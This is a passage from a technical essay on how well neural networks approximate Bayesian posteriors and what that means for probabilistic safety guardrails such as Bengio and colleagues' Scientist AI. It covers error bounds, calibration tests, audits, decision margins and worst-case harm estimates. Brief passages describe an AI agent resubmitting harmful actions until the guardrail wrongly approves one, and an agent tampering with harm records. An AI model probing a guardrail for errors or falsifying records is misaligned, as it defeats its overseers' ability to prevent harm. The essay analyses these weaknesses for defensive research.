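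With up to about 64 vectors on the list, the transformer matched the list's posterior mean and did poorly on new vectors. With longer lists, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new vectors than the list's posterior would have. More training data brought the transformer closer to the list's posterior until the list length passed a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors, after which more data brought it closer to ridge regression, although its training loss would have been lower at the list's posterior.

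The threshold also depended on the network. A smaller transformer had a threshold of roughly 2,900 vectors, and adding layers or widening the network raised it. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, lowered it. This suggests that a network with more capacity can store a longer list of vectors. Consistent with this, *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* proves that a simplified single-layer transformer needs only a small number of training tasks to come close to the best ridge regression. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, a 2025 follow-up, used a different measure of variety and found a similar transition, from networks that work only within the training distribution to ones that generalise beyond it.

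Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference on the training distribution cannot fully explain what transformers learn. Whether this departure counts as an error depends on which prior the designer intended. If the list of training tasks is only a sample from the intended prior, the network is closer to the intended posterior than the predictor that minimizes its training objective. If the list is itself the intended prior, the network has a posterior error, and more training makes it worse. Feder and Urbanke avoided this conflict by drawing new parameters for every sequence.

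A network with the wrong posterior can also predict the next observation correctly. After seven heads in ten tosses, a network could give heads a probability of 0.667 because its posterior puts all its weight on a two-thirds chance of heads. That matches the exact prediction for the next toss, but the network would give ten tails in a row a probability of one in 59,000 instead of one in 1,230.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recovered the posterior implied by a network's predictions. For a coin, the network is given some tosses and then generates a long continuation, using its own earlier outputs as data. The frequency of heads in the whole sequence gives one sample of θ, the probability of heads, and many repetitions give a distribution. Starting with no tosses recovers the network's prior. In their test, a network trained with a uniform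 prior was given 32 tosses with five heads. The recovered posterior closely matched the exact one, and the recovered prior closely matched the uniform prior. The method is valid only if the order of the tosses does not affect the network's probabilities, at least eventually.

Aswadi and colleagues also applied the method to networks trained on fixed lists of problems. With only eight regression vectors on the list, the recovered posterior matched the list's posterior on problems from the list. On a problem outside the list, it matched neither the list's posterior nor the broader one, and they could not tell whether the network or the method caused the mismatch. On a task of drawing coloured balls from an urn, lengthening the list shifted the recovered posterior towards the broader one. A comparison of the networks' predictions at the same prompt length did not show this shift.

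The length of training also affected which posterior the network approximated. With 32 regression vectors, it first approximated the posterior under the broader prior and later the one under the list's prior. Stopping early would therefore give a network that did better on new problems but was further from the stated optimum than one trained for longer.

### Language models and the martingale property

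A language model trained on human text has no stated prior, so nobody can compute its exact posterior. But we can still use its predictions to test whether it behaves like a Bayesian with some prior. If the order of the observations doesn't matter, a Bayesian expects to give a later outcome the same probability after the next observation as it does now. A sequence of probabilities with this property is called a *martingale*.

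The coin shows how this works. After seven heads in ten tosses, the probability of heads is 8/12. Another head would raise it to 9/13, and a tail would lower it to 8/13. The expected new value is

(2/3)(9/13) + (1/3)(8/13) = 2/3.

The next toss will change the prediction, but nobody can say in advance in which direction it will move on average.

The earlier predictor with one adjustable number, which mixes the observed frequency with one half in fixed proportions, also gives 0.667 when tuned to ten tosses. But if the next toss follows that prediction, the expected prediction afterwards is 0.664. If the predictor keeps generating tosses and treating them as data, its expected prediction falls to about 0.61 after 100 tosses, even though the generated tosses contain no new information about the coin.

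A predictor can pass the test without having the right posterior. The maximum-likelihood predictor does so here, since 0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) use the example of a clinical trial to explain why drift matters. A drug company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to simulate the other 50, to help decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model's predictions drift as it conditions on its own simulated patients, those patients change the estimated effect of the drug without adding any evidence.

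One study tested versions of Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by showing each model 50 simulated coin tosses and repeatedly having it generate more. The study compared each model's drift with the range that sampling noise would produce in an exact Bayesian predictor. Over 25 generated tosses, most models stayed inside the range, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Over 100 tosses, the models fell outside more often.

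The models did worse on Falck and colleagues' other tests. When the data were numbers from a normal distribution, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed when the data were short written records of symptoms and disease. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 gained certainty more slowly than a Bayesian would as they saw more coin tosses, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few tosses.

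Falck and colleagues conclude that these models are not Bayesian when they learn from examples in a prompt. Their tests support a narrower conclusion, because the tests assume that the order of the examples is irrelevant. A Bayesian who suspects that a coin changes over time can expect their own predictions to drift, and there are plenty of reasons to expect change in ordinary text. Long continuations are also a severe test, because a model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step will do so within 100 steps 63% of the time. Falck and colleagues kept the sequences short and removed outliers to allow for this.

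These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones might do better. Either way, the results are weak evidence about a network trained on a specified prior, because these language models were not trained to match the posterior that the tests use as a reference. Feder and Urbanke make the related point that there is no exact Bayesian predictor for a network to approach if the training data do not come from repeated draws from a stable family of sources.

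TabPFN, the network for tabular data that Nagler studied, is a better test case because its developers did train it on a specified prior. According to Aswadi and colleagues, Fortini and colleagues tested it for a relaxed version of the martingale property, but the tests needed so many samples that the results were inconclusive. It is therefore still unknown whether TabPFN, one of the most widely studied prior-data fitted networks, behaves consistently with any single posterior.

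### Whether more computing closes the gap

Feder and Urbanke compared two-layer transformers with larger ones on several of their families. The gaps below are in bits per symbol, and paired figures come from two training runs.

| Problem | Two layers | Larger network | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with known labels, largest gap | 0.124 | 0.044, 0.049 | Four layers, same training data |
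| Control family with no shared preference, largest gap | 0.087 | 0.037, 0.041 | Four layers, same training data |
| Mixture of three families, after 4 symbols | 0.0197, 0.0190 | 0.0052, 0.0025 | Four layers, same training data |
| Pairs with hidden labels, after 1,024 symbols | 0.105, 0.096 | 0.0024, 0.0019 | Eight layers, more training data |

The last row shows the largest improvement. In this family, 16 symbols stand for pairs of numbers, but the assignment of symbols to pairs changes with every sequence, so the network has to infer which symbols belong together as it processes the sequence. The two-layer transformers did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs, so they had probably not found the structure. The eight-layer transformers came close to the exact predictor, which averages over all 21 trillion possible assignments.

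The training data stayed the same in the first three rows, so the added layers explain the improvement. In the last row, the network's size, the amount of data and the training schedule all changed, so it is unclear which mattered. The study's largest networks had 26 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has.

The remaining gaps are averages, so they don't rule out large errors on individual predictions. Even with the 0.0024-bit gap in the last row, the network could assign a probability of 0.01 where the posterior probability is 0.5 in about one prediction in a thousand, though nothing suggests that the errors are concentrated this way.

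Size alone does not determine the gap, either. Agarwal and colleagues report results for two transformers with about 2.7 million parameters on the hidden-state problem. The one tuned for that problem had an entropy error of 0.000075 bits, while the one used to compare architectures had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times as large. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, had an error of 0.41 bits with 4.8 million parameters. Mamba, a newer design, had an error of 0.024 bits with 3.8 million parameters, although it learned more slowly than the transformer on a task that required looking up stored pairs of symbols. In Falck and colleagues' coin tests, GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3. They suggest that training GPT-4 to follow instructions may be the reason.

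More computation therefore seems to help most when the training data keep coming from the intended prior and the architecture suits the problem. Both conditions are harder to meet for Scientist AI. Accurate predictions of coin tosses or symbols also give little evidence about whether its theory generator would find all the important theories.

The choice of test problems may also make the approximations look better than they generally are. Researchers chose most of these problems because a computer could find the posterior, or a good approximation to it, in a reasonable time. Problems like the 300-switch puzzle are missing because the reference answer would usually take too long to compute. The small transformers failed to find the structure that the posterior depends on in the hidden pairs problems, which were among the hardest that Feder and Urbanke could still solve exactly.

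## Measuring the error when the exact posterior is unknown

Nobody will be able to compute the exact posterior for most of the questions a guardrail has to answer, but its developers can still learn something about its error. A few methods put an upper limit on the error, usually only on average. The others can reveal mistakes, but finding none is only weak evidence that the guardrail is accurate. The easiest place to start is the training loss, which the developers already have.

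### From loss to error

Suppose J is the average, over queries weighted as in training, of the KL divergence from the posterior's answer p to the predictor's answer q. Pinsker's inequality converts each divergence into a distance between the two answers:

KL(p ‖ q) ≥ 2(p − q)².

To prove it, hold p fixed and subtract the right side from the left. The difference is zero at q = p, and its slope as q increases is

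(q − p) × [1/(q(1 − q)) − 4].

The bracket is never negative, because q(1 − q) is at most 1/4. The difference therefore falls until q reaches p and rises after that, so it never drops below zero.

Averaging over the queries gives an average squared error of at most J/2, which is 0.0005 if the average excess loss is 0.001 nats. Markov's inequality then limits how common large errors can be. If non-negative numbers have an average of m, at most a fraction m/a of them can be a or larger. An error of 0.1 has a square of 0.01, so at most 0.0005/0.01, or 5%, of the predictions can be off by 0.1 or more. A predictor could come close to this limit, because answering 0.4 where the posterior is 0.5 adds 0.0204 nats, so it could do this on 4.9% of queries.

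For a single query, the same steps give only a weak bound. A query with training weight w contributes at least 2w(p − q)² to J, so its error is at most √(J/(2w)). With an excess loss of 0.001 nats and a weight of one in a million, this bound is about 22, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. At the same excess loss, the query would need 5% of the training weight to guarantee an error of at most 0.1.

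Small risks need a separate calculation, because Pinsker's inequality is weak near zero. In *Safety from Honesty*, Bengio and colleagues define an answer as overconfident at level ρ if it is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 but the posterior's answer is more than ρ away from that extreme. At ρ = 0.1, this includes reporting a risk below 5% when the posterior puts it above 10%. Each such answer adds at least 0.0207 nats to the total divergence, so if the average divergence is 0.001 nats, at most 4.8% of answers can be overconfident in this way. At ρ = 0.01, which includes reporting a risk below 0.5% when the posterior puts it above 1%, the limit is 51%. Below about ρ = 0.005, every answer could be overconfident with the same average divergence.

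All these limits depend on the excess loss, so calculating them requires knowing the minimum loss. The coin network's loss of 0.541 nats was roughly 0.002 nats above the minimum, so at most about a tenth of its answers could be off by more than 0.1. Someone who knew only the simulator's lower bound of 0.5 nats would have to allow for an excess of 0.041 nats. The limit would then be 205% of answers, which rules nothing out. Training a better network does not establish the minimum either. If the better network's loss is 0.0015 nats lower, the original network's excess is at least 0.0015 nats, but both could be far above the minimum.

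Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, make a similar complaint about variational inference. They call the ELBO nearly useless for judging an approximation, because users have no threshold above which they can trust the approximation. For example, recording lengths in centimetres instead of metres lowers the ELBO by ln 100, or 4.6 nats, per measurement without changing the posterior.

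The trajectory balance loss has a known minimum of zero, but it is not a KL divergence, so bounding the posterior error from it takes a separate argument. If the two sides of the balance equation agree to within a factor of e^ε for every trajectory, then every explanation's probability is within a factor of e^(2ε) of its posterior probability. This follows from summing over the trajectories that lead to each explanation, and then over all explanations. For ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.22. However, an average over sampled trajectories cannot establish that the two sides agree this closely for every trajectory.

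### Bounding the evidence from both sides

If the unknown minimum is ln Z, the logarithm of the evidence, the obvious remedy is to trap it between two estimates. For the wet grass, take the approximation q that gives each of the three explanations a probability of one third. The ELBO, which lies below ln Z, is the average of ln[w(h)/q(h)] over explanations drawn from q, where w is the prior times the likelihood. If the draws come from the posterior instead, the average of the same quantity lies above ln Z:

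average under q = ln Z − KL(q ‖ P_n) = −3.276,

average under P_n = ln Z + KL(P_n ‖ q) = −3.160.

The gap of 0.116 nats is the sum of the two divergences, so neither divergence can be larger than the gap. The true value of KL(q ‖ P_n) is 0.057. Pinsker's inequality also holds for distributions over many outcomes, so no event's probability can be off by more than √(0.116/2), or 0.24. The largest actual error is 0.17, for rain alone.

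An exact draw from the posterior is hard to get, and the approximation was supposed to provide one. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) solves this problem for simulated data. A program draws a hypothesis from the prior and then draws data from that hypothesis. Drawing the data first and then a hypothesis from the posterior would produce the same pairs with the same frequencies. The hypothesis that generated a simulated dataset is therefore one exact draw from the posterior for that dataset.

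In a large problem, the gap from this simple version would be enormous because q and the posterior overlap very little. Grosse and colleagues replace the single comparison with a chain of small ones, which starts at the prior and increases the influence of the data in many steps until it reaches the posterior. Running the chain forwards tends to underestimate ln Z, and running it backwards from the exact posterior draw tends to overestimate it. By Markov's inequality, a forward run has less than a 5% chance of overestimating ln Z by more than 3 nats, and the same limit applies to a backward run underestimating it by that much. With enough steps, the two estimates converge. Subtracting a network's ELBO from the upper estimate gives an estimated upper limit on the network's KL divergence.

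Grosse and colleagues regard agreement to within about 1 nat as good enough for comparing statistical models, where errors of a few nats rarely matter. Much smaller errors matter for a guardrail. A KL divergence of 1 nat allows a probability to be wrong by up to 0.71, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires a gap of no more than 0.02 nats. Developers would have to average many runs to measure a gap that small.

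The method also fails if an approximate draw replaces the exact one. In the wet grass example, one generator gives rain alone a probability of 2/3, the sprinkler alone 1/3 and "both" zero. For each explanation it can produce, w/q is 0.03. If its own samples are used in place of posterior draws, both averages equal ln 0.03 and the gap is zero, although its KL divergence from the posterior is 0.29 nats. Exact draws would reveal the error, because a quarter of them would be "both", and dividing by its zero probability makes the upper estimate infinite.

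Grosse and colleagues knew of no way to get accurate upper bounds for real data. Proving a lower bound only requires finding some good explanations, while proving an upper bound requires showing that there are no other good ones. They suggest that results on realistic simulations give a rough idea of accuracy on real data, but no guarantee. Making simulations realistic can be hard even for small models. In their own tests, they had to fix some settings by hand, because datasets drawn from a broad prior usually had structure too weak to detect or too obvious to be a useful test. A prior over all causal models would be far broader.

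### Importance weights and sample size

Practitioners with real data can still compare the approximation q with w if they can calculate w. They draw hypotheses from q and compute the ratio w/q for each. If q is the posterior, every ratio equals Z. A hypothesis with an unusually large ratio has too little probability under q. They can also use the ratios to correct the approximation, a method called *importance sampling*. For the uniform q above, the ratios are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03, and dividing each by their sum gives the exact posterior, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

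Correcting an approximation with the ratios fails when a few huge ratios dominate the total. A statistic called *k-hat* measures this risk. A program fits a curve to the largest ratios, 300 of them in a sample of 10,000, to estimate how slowly their frequency declines with size. K-hat is the estimate of the curve's shape, k, which is larger when extreme ratios are more common. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) recommends a warning when k-hat exceeds 0.7, and Yao and colleagues use the same threshold to reject a variational approximation. They consider the approximation close to the posterior when k-hat is below 0.5, and imperfect but useful between 0.5 and 0.7, where they advise correcting it with the ratios. *Fast Variational Boosting for Latent Variable Models* (2025) still accepts an approximation when k-hat is below 0.7.

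An approximation can meet that standard and still greatly underestimate the risk of a rare harm. If the posterior and the approximation are normal distributions with the same centre, and the approximation is narrower, k is 1 minus the square of the approximation's standard deviation divided by the posterior's. An approximation 55% as wide as the posterior therefore has a k of 0.7. Suppose harm occurs if the unknown quantity is more than three posterior standard deviations above the centre. The risk is about one in 740 under the posterior, but one in 46 million under the approximation.

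Yao and colleagues also warn against computing k for one variable at a time. That k is never larger than the k for all variables together, and it can be very small even when the approximation for that variable is badly wrong, for example because its tails are too heavy. K-hat can also give false alarms. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024) found that k-hat was not an effective guide to the quality of its distance estimates for exploding stars. Yao and colleagues had noted that an approximation can give a good central estimate while missing the shape of the whole posterior.

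Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that in many large problems, correcting samples from q to match P_n takes roughly exp(KL(P_n ‖ q)) samples. A divergence of 5 nats requires about 150 samples, and one of 20 nats requires nearly 500 million. In one of their examples, each sample is a run of 100 fair coin tosses, and the target is the distribution for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The divergence is 0.082 nats per toss, or 8.2 in total, which requires a few thousand samples. With 1,000 tosses, it would be 82 nats, which would require about 10³⁵ samples. A small error in each of many variables can therefore make the joint distribution take too many samples to correct.

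Their result also undermines the common practice of estimating the variance of the answer from the same samples and stopping when it is small. In the 100-toss example, this estimate stayed small at sample sizes where the answer was still wrong, because the rare draws that would have raised it had not yet appeared. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size by which the estimate will very probably have fallen below it, whatever the problem. They suggest measuring the average share of the total weight that falls on the largest ratio. A large share means the sample is too small.

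Even this alternative can miss an explanation that q almost never generates. In an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, q spreads its probability evenly over N possibilities, while the target puts about half of its probability on one of them. If N is a million, a sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including that one. If the sample misses it, all the ratios are identical, as they would be if q were perfect. A sample from q can therefore fail to reveal the error Bengio fears most, a missing hypothesis with high posterior probability.

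Estimating the probability of a rare harm takes even more samples. The number needed to estimate an event's probability to within a small percentage of its value depends on the divergence from the posterior restricted to that event to q. If q is exact and the risk is one in a million, this divergence is ln 1,000,000, so the estimate needs about a million samples. The narrow normal approximation would need at least 46 million samples to produce even one harmful case, although the posterior would produce one in every 740 draws. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) closes a gap in this theory by giving a necessary and sufficient condition for the estimate to converge. Chatterjee and Diaconis's bounds hold for finite samples, but applying them requires detailed knowledge of the posterior, which the practitioner lacks.

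### Calibration and coverage

Some tests require neither w nor the evidence, only a simulator. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe one that works for any method that can produce posterior samples:

1. Draw a value of θ from the prior and simulate a dataset from it.
2. Give the dataset to the method and collect, say, 99 samples from its posterior.
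3. Count how many of the samples are smaller than the true θ. This is the rank, from 0 to 99.
4. Repeat many times and plot the ranks.

If the method is exact, the true θ and the 99 samples are all draws from the same posterior, so every rank is equally likely and the plot is flat apart from noise. If the method's posteriors are too narrow, the true value often lies outside all the samples and the ranks pile up at both ends. Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and a consistent bias tilts the plot. *Modelling variability power spectra of active galaxies from irregular time series* (2025), an astronomy paper, applied the test to three parameters and two sampling algorithms.

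A *coverage test* is simpler: it measures how often a method's 95% interval contains the true value. For the normal approximation that was 55% as wide as the posterior and just reached the k-hat threshold, that would happen only 72% of the time, and 100 simulations would be enough to reveal the shortfall. Coverage tests take little computation with amortised networks, since each simulated dataset needs one pass through the network instead of a fresh calculation.

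However, a model that ignores its data can pass these checks. For example, a coin network could return the uniform prior whatever tosses it receives. The true θ and the 99 samples would all come from that prior, so every rank would again be equally likely, and the network's 95% intervals would contain the true θ 95% of the time. The network would also give every next toss a 0.5 probability of heads, and half of those tosses would land heads across all simulated coins. It would be perfectly calibrated by these standards, yet after seven heads in ten tosses it would still answer 0.5, where the posterior's answer is 0.667. A guardrail could pass in the same way if it always reported the average rate of harm, regardless of the proposed action.

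The loss immediately shows that this network is not optimal, because its average loss is 0.693 nats and another network has reached 0.541. Ranks also reveal the problem if they are based on a quantity that involves the data, such as how well each θ explains the observed tosses, instead of on θ itself. An exact posterior still produces a flat plot, but the plot for the network that ignores its data slopes steeply, because the true θ explains the tosses better than a random draw from the prior about four times in five.

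Errors can also cancel. If a network's intervals were 55% of the correct width on 18% of datasets, and so wide on the rest that they always contained the truth, overall coverage would be 95%. Even without cancellation, if the intervals are that narrow on only 1% of datasets and correct on the rest, coverage falls only from 95% to 94.8%. Developers would need about 35,000 simulations for that drop to be twice the typical sampling noise. They can look for these errors by testing different kinds of dataset separately, but only if they know which kinds to separate.

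Talts and colleagues state that passing simulation-based calibration gives no guarantee for any single observation, and no guarantee that the model is rich enough to describe reality. This matters more for Scientist AI than for most applications, because the test averages over datasets that the prior might have produced, while Scientist AI conditions on one dataset, the actual record of the world. Yao and colleagues recommend reading such tests conservatively, since a method that fails will not perform well on the model in question, but passing does not rule out doing badly on real data.

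### Contradictions and disagreement

A predictor's contradictions can be detected without a simulator. If it gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its opposite 0.4, the two add up to 1.1, so at least one is wrong by 0.05 or more. The earlier inconsistent answers about the wet grass were 0.75 for rain, 1/3 for the sprinkler given rain, and 0.4 for both. Solving for the smallest adjustments that make them consistent shows that at least one is off by about 0.07 or more. A useful check for a guardrail is that the predictor never gives harm through one particular mechanism a higher probability than harm of any kind. The martingale tests of language models are also consistency checks.

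These checks work on real queries and need no reference answer, and each contradiction gives a lower bound on the error. But they can't show that the error is small, since a predictor can be fully consistent and still far from the posterior. Penalising contradictions during training also makes the checks weaker evidence, because the network has then been trained to pass them.

Comparing independently trained networks has a similar limitation. If two networks give 0.2 and 0.6 to the same query, at least one is wrong by 0.2 or more. If they agree, both may be right or both may have made the same mistake. For a group of networks answering one query,

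average squared error = (error of the average answer)² + variance of the answers.

Disagreement among networks measures only the variance of their answers. Suppose five networks give an action a 2%, 3%, 2%, 4% and 4% chance of causing harm, and the posterior's answer is 30%. Their answers have a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points, but their average is wrong by 27 points. The variance accounts for about a thousandth of the average squared error. Averaging the answers removes the variance but leaves the 27-point error.

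Networks with the same design and training data share many errors. Every successful run of the restricted variational method on the wet grass would give rain a probability of 1, so the runs would agree perfectly and all be wrong by 0.25. The bias that Nagler found in TabPFN on large tables came from its architecture, so another random seed would not remove it. Networks trained on simulations from one world model will all miss a hazard that the world model leaves out. Using different algorithms helps, but Grosse and colleagues cite Iain Murray's observation that seemingly very different algorithms can return nearly the same value with high confidence and all be far from the truth.

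Networks are wrong together much more often when their errors share a cause. If two networks each make a serious error on 1% of queries, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on one query in 10,000. If half of each network's errors have a common cause, both are wrong on at least one query in 200. With eight more networks that have the same weakness, all ten would still be wrong on at least one query in 200.

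Another option is to query the predictor about its own error. Bengio and colleagues point out that a statement such as "the posterior probability of harm is below 1%" is a mathematical claim, true or false given the prior and data, so the predictor can assign it a probability. In practice, that probability would reflect uncertainty due to limited computation. It could be useful when the network has learned which kinds of query it tends to get wrong, but it is weak evidence about a hazard the network does not account for, because the same omission would affect both the original estimate and the estimate of its error.

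### When the queries change

Each average in these methods is taken over some collection of queries or datasets, so a bound based on it can weaken when the model is used on a different mix. Suppose the loss implies that at most 5% of queries, weighted as in training, are wrong by more than 0.1. If no kind of query is more than twice as common in use as in training, the limit rises to 10%. If some kinds can be 20 times as common, the limit is 100%, which rules nothing out. In the earlier example of a shift in queries, one kind became 1,000 times as common.

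If developers know how the proportions have changed, they can reweight their test results. Reweighting does not help when the choice of queries depends on the predictor's mistakes. Suppose a guardrail of the kind Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 wrongly approves one in 1,000 harmful actions, and an AI agent submits different harmful actions until one passes. If the errors are independent, the agent has a 63% chance of getting one approved within 1,000 attempts, even though the guardrail's average accuracy has not changed. *Safety from Honesty* leaves adversarial queries outside its scope.

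An audit of queries from actual use does not depend on the training weights. The auditor draws queries at random from those the guardrail has received and computes a reference answer to each by a slower method. If a sample of 3,000 queries includes no error above 0.1, then with 95% confidence fewer than one in 1,000 of the queries in that period had such an error, because (1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 0.05. This calculation assumes nothing about the network. The auditor would need about three million queries to establish a rate below one in a million, and would need to repeat the audit whenever the mix of queries changes.

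Reliable reference answers are the hardest part of the audit to get. If the slow method is an approximation, it needs its own error estimate, and if it makes the same errors as the network, the audit will miss them. The slow method may never finish on queries like the 300-switch puzzle, and an audit that leaves those queries out can't measure the network's error on them.

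## Setting margins for decisions

Suppose a guardrail may release an answer only if the posterior probability that it causes harm is below 0.05, and the predictor's error is known to be at most 0.02. The guardrail cannot compute the posterior's answer, but whenever the prediction is below 0.03, the posterior's answer must be below 0.05. It therefore releases answers whose predicted harm is below 0.03 and withholds the rest:

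release if predicted harm < limit − error bound.

This margin blocks some acceptable answers. If the posterior risk is 0.02, the prediction could be anywhere from 0 to 0.04, so the guardrail may withhold the answer. The guardrail is certain to release an answer only if its posterior risk is below 0.01. If the error bound were 0.03, it might withhold an answer with no posterior risk. If the bound were 0.05 or more, it would release nothing.

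In *Safety from Honesty*, Bengio and colleagues propose a margin of this kind for an error bound that holds on all but a small fraction of queries. The exceptions can make up a larger share of released answers than of all queries, because a prediction that is far too low is likely to pass the guardrail. If 1% of queries break the bound and the guardrail releases a tenth of all answers, up to 10% of the released answers could be over the limit. Auditing only the released answers would measure this rate directly.

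### Limits of one in a million

Subtracting an error bound from a very small limit rarely works. An error bound of 0.001 would be excellent for most purposes, but it is a thousand times a limit of one in a million.

A bound on the error in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), can still be useful. Suppose the guardrail's limit on risk is one in a million, or −13.8 in log-odds. If the predicted log-odds are wrong by at most 0.5, the predicted odds are within a factor of 1.65 of the posterior's, so the guardrail can release answers with a predicted risk below one in 1.65 million. If the odds could be wrong by a factor of ten, it could still release answers with a predicted risk below one in ten million. A margin in log-odds divides the limit instead of subtracting from it, so the reduced limit is always above zero.

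Accuracy in log-odds is hard to get from training. Reporting a risk of one in a million as one in a billion adds only about 0.000006 nats to the KL divergence, so a model could make this mistake on every query and still have an average excess loss below 0.001 nats.

The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty* withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by at least some threshold. To stop the odds from doubling, the increase must stay below 0.69. If the log-odds with and without release can each be wrong by 0.2, their difference can be wrong by 0.4, so the threshold has to be 0.29. This rule limits only the relative increase in risk, so a designer who wants to cap the total risk needs a second limit. Doubling the odds turns a probability of one in a million into two in a million, but turns 10% into about 18%.

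### Epistemic caution

Bengio and colleagues prove a property called *epistemic caution*, which is weaker than an error bound for a particular amount of training. They do not give such a bound. Epistemic caution concerns the overconfident answers defined earlier. At level 0.1, an answer is a failure if it is above 0.95 when the posterior's is below 0.90, or below 0.05 when the posterior's is above 0.10. Training produces epistemic caution if, at every level, the share of failures among the queries users ask tends to zero as training continues.

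This definition ignores errors made without enough confidence. At level 0.1, predicting 0.94 when the posterior is 0.10 is not a failure, and a predictor that always outputs 0.5 does not fail at any level. For a guardrail, the natural level is its risk limit. If the limit is one in a million and the guardrail releases only answers with a predicted risk below one in two million, every released answer whose risk exceeds the limit is a failure at that level.

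The proof has three steps:

1. In every failure, the two answers differ by more than half the level, which is 0.05 at level 0.1.
2. Assume that the predictor converges to the posterior on deployment queries. This means that there is a tolerance that shrinks to zero during training, and that the share of queries with errors above it also tends to zero.
3. Once the tolerance is below 0.05, every failure is a query with an error above the tolerance, so the share of failures tends to zero too.

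The argument depends mostly on the second step. That step would follow if the loss fell to zero and the mix of queries stayed fixed, because the answers would then converge on every query. A finite number of queries makes up almost all of any fixed mix, so the errors on those would eventually all be small. In practice, limited capacity or imperfect optimisation can keep the loss above zero, and an agent that searches for the guardrail's mistakes changes the mix of queries as the guardrail changes. At a level of one in a million, the third step also requires a tolerance below one in two million.

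### Harm under the true theory

A margin for error in approximating the posterior does not help if the posterior itself gives too little weight to the true theory. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues looked for an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory, without knowing which theory is true.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
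|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.027 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The posterior predictive probability of harm is the sum of the products, 0.045, which is under a limit of 0.05. But if theory B is true, the real risk is 0.30. A more cautious guardrail would use the highest risk under any theory that is still plausible, but it is difficult to decide which theories count as plausible.

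When the observations are independent draws from one distribution, Doob's theorem implies that the true theory eventually has more posterior weight than any other. From then on, the guardrail can pick the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, and use that theory's harm probability, here 0.30. This does not underestimate the true theory's harm probability. Let the chosen theory have weight w and harm probability h, and the true theory w\* and h\*. The chosen theory has the largest product, so wh ≥ w\*h\*. The true theory has the largest weight, so w\*h ≥ wh. Together these give h ≥ h\*.

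The theorem does not specify how much data this takes, and before that point the estimate can be too low. If C were true, 0.30 would be a third of the real risk. The estimate can also stay too high for a long time. If the true risk is one in a million, a theory that predicts certain harm has the larger product until its weight falls below about one in a million.

An agent's observations are usually not independent, because its earlier actions affect what it sees next. The true theory may then never have the largest posterior weight, but its weight is still unlikely to fall far. Bengio and colleagues show this using the inverse of that weight, which does not rise on average when the data come from the true theory. Suppose a coin is fair, the only rival theory is that it lands heads 70% of the time, and both theories start with equal weight. The inverse weight of the true theory starts at 2,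 then rises to 2.4 after heads or falls to 1.6 after tails, so its average is still 2. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ.

If the true theory had a prior weight of 0.1, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior weight never falls below 0.005. The guardrail can rank the theories by weight and keep each one that makes up at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and the theories above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the list always includes the true theory, so the guardrail's estimate, the highest harm probability on the list, is at least the true one. With α just under 0.005, all three pesticide theories stay on the list and the estimate is 0.90. Raising α to 0.05 removes C and lowers the estimate to 0.30, but the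 95% guarantee no longer holds.

The designer doesn't know the true theory's prior weight, which may be tiny. Under a prior that halves with each bit of length, a theory 100 bits long has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 4 × 10⁻³². With α that small, the list of theories will probably include one that predicts disaster from almost any action.

Keeping unlikely theories helps with one kind of tampering. Suppose one theory concerns actual harm and another concerns only recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, no observation can separate the two, so a small enough α keeps both. If the theory of actual harm counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

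*CIVeX* (2026) applies a similar worst-case rule to the actions of language-model agents. It allows an action only if a lower confidence bound on the action's benefit is at least zero under every candidate causal model. If the true model is among the candidates, this limits the probability that a proposed action is both allowed and does net damage. As with the earlier margin, the damaging share of allowed actions can exceed this limit. If the limit is 5% and the system allows a tenth of proposed actions, up to half of those allowed could be damaging.

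### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start, so a program can compute the exact posterior after every pull.

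The agent favours the arms it expects to give the highest rewards. But if a reward exceeds a threshold, set at about the best arm's average reward, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. An episode also ends after 25 pulls or if the guardrail blocks every arm.

Each guardrail blocked an arm when its estimated probability of an explosion exceeded a limit. The researchers compared four estimates over 10,000 episodes:

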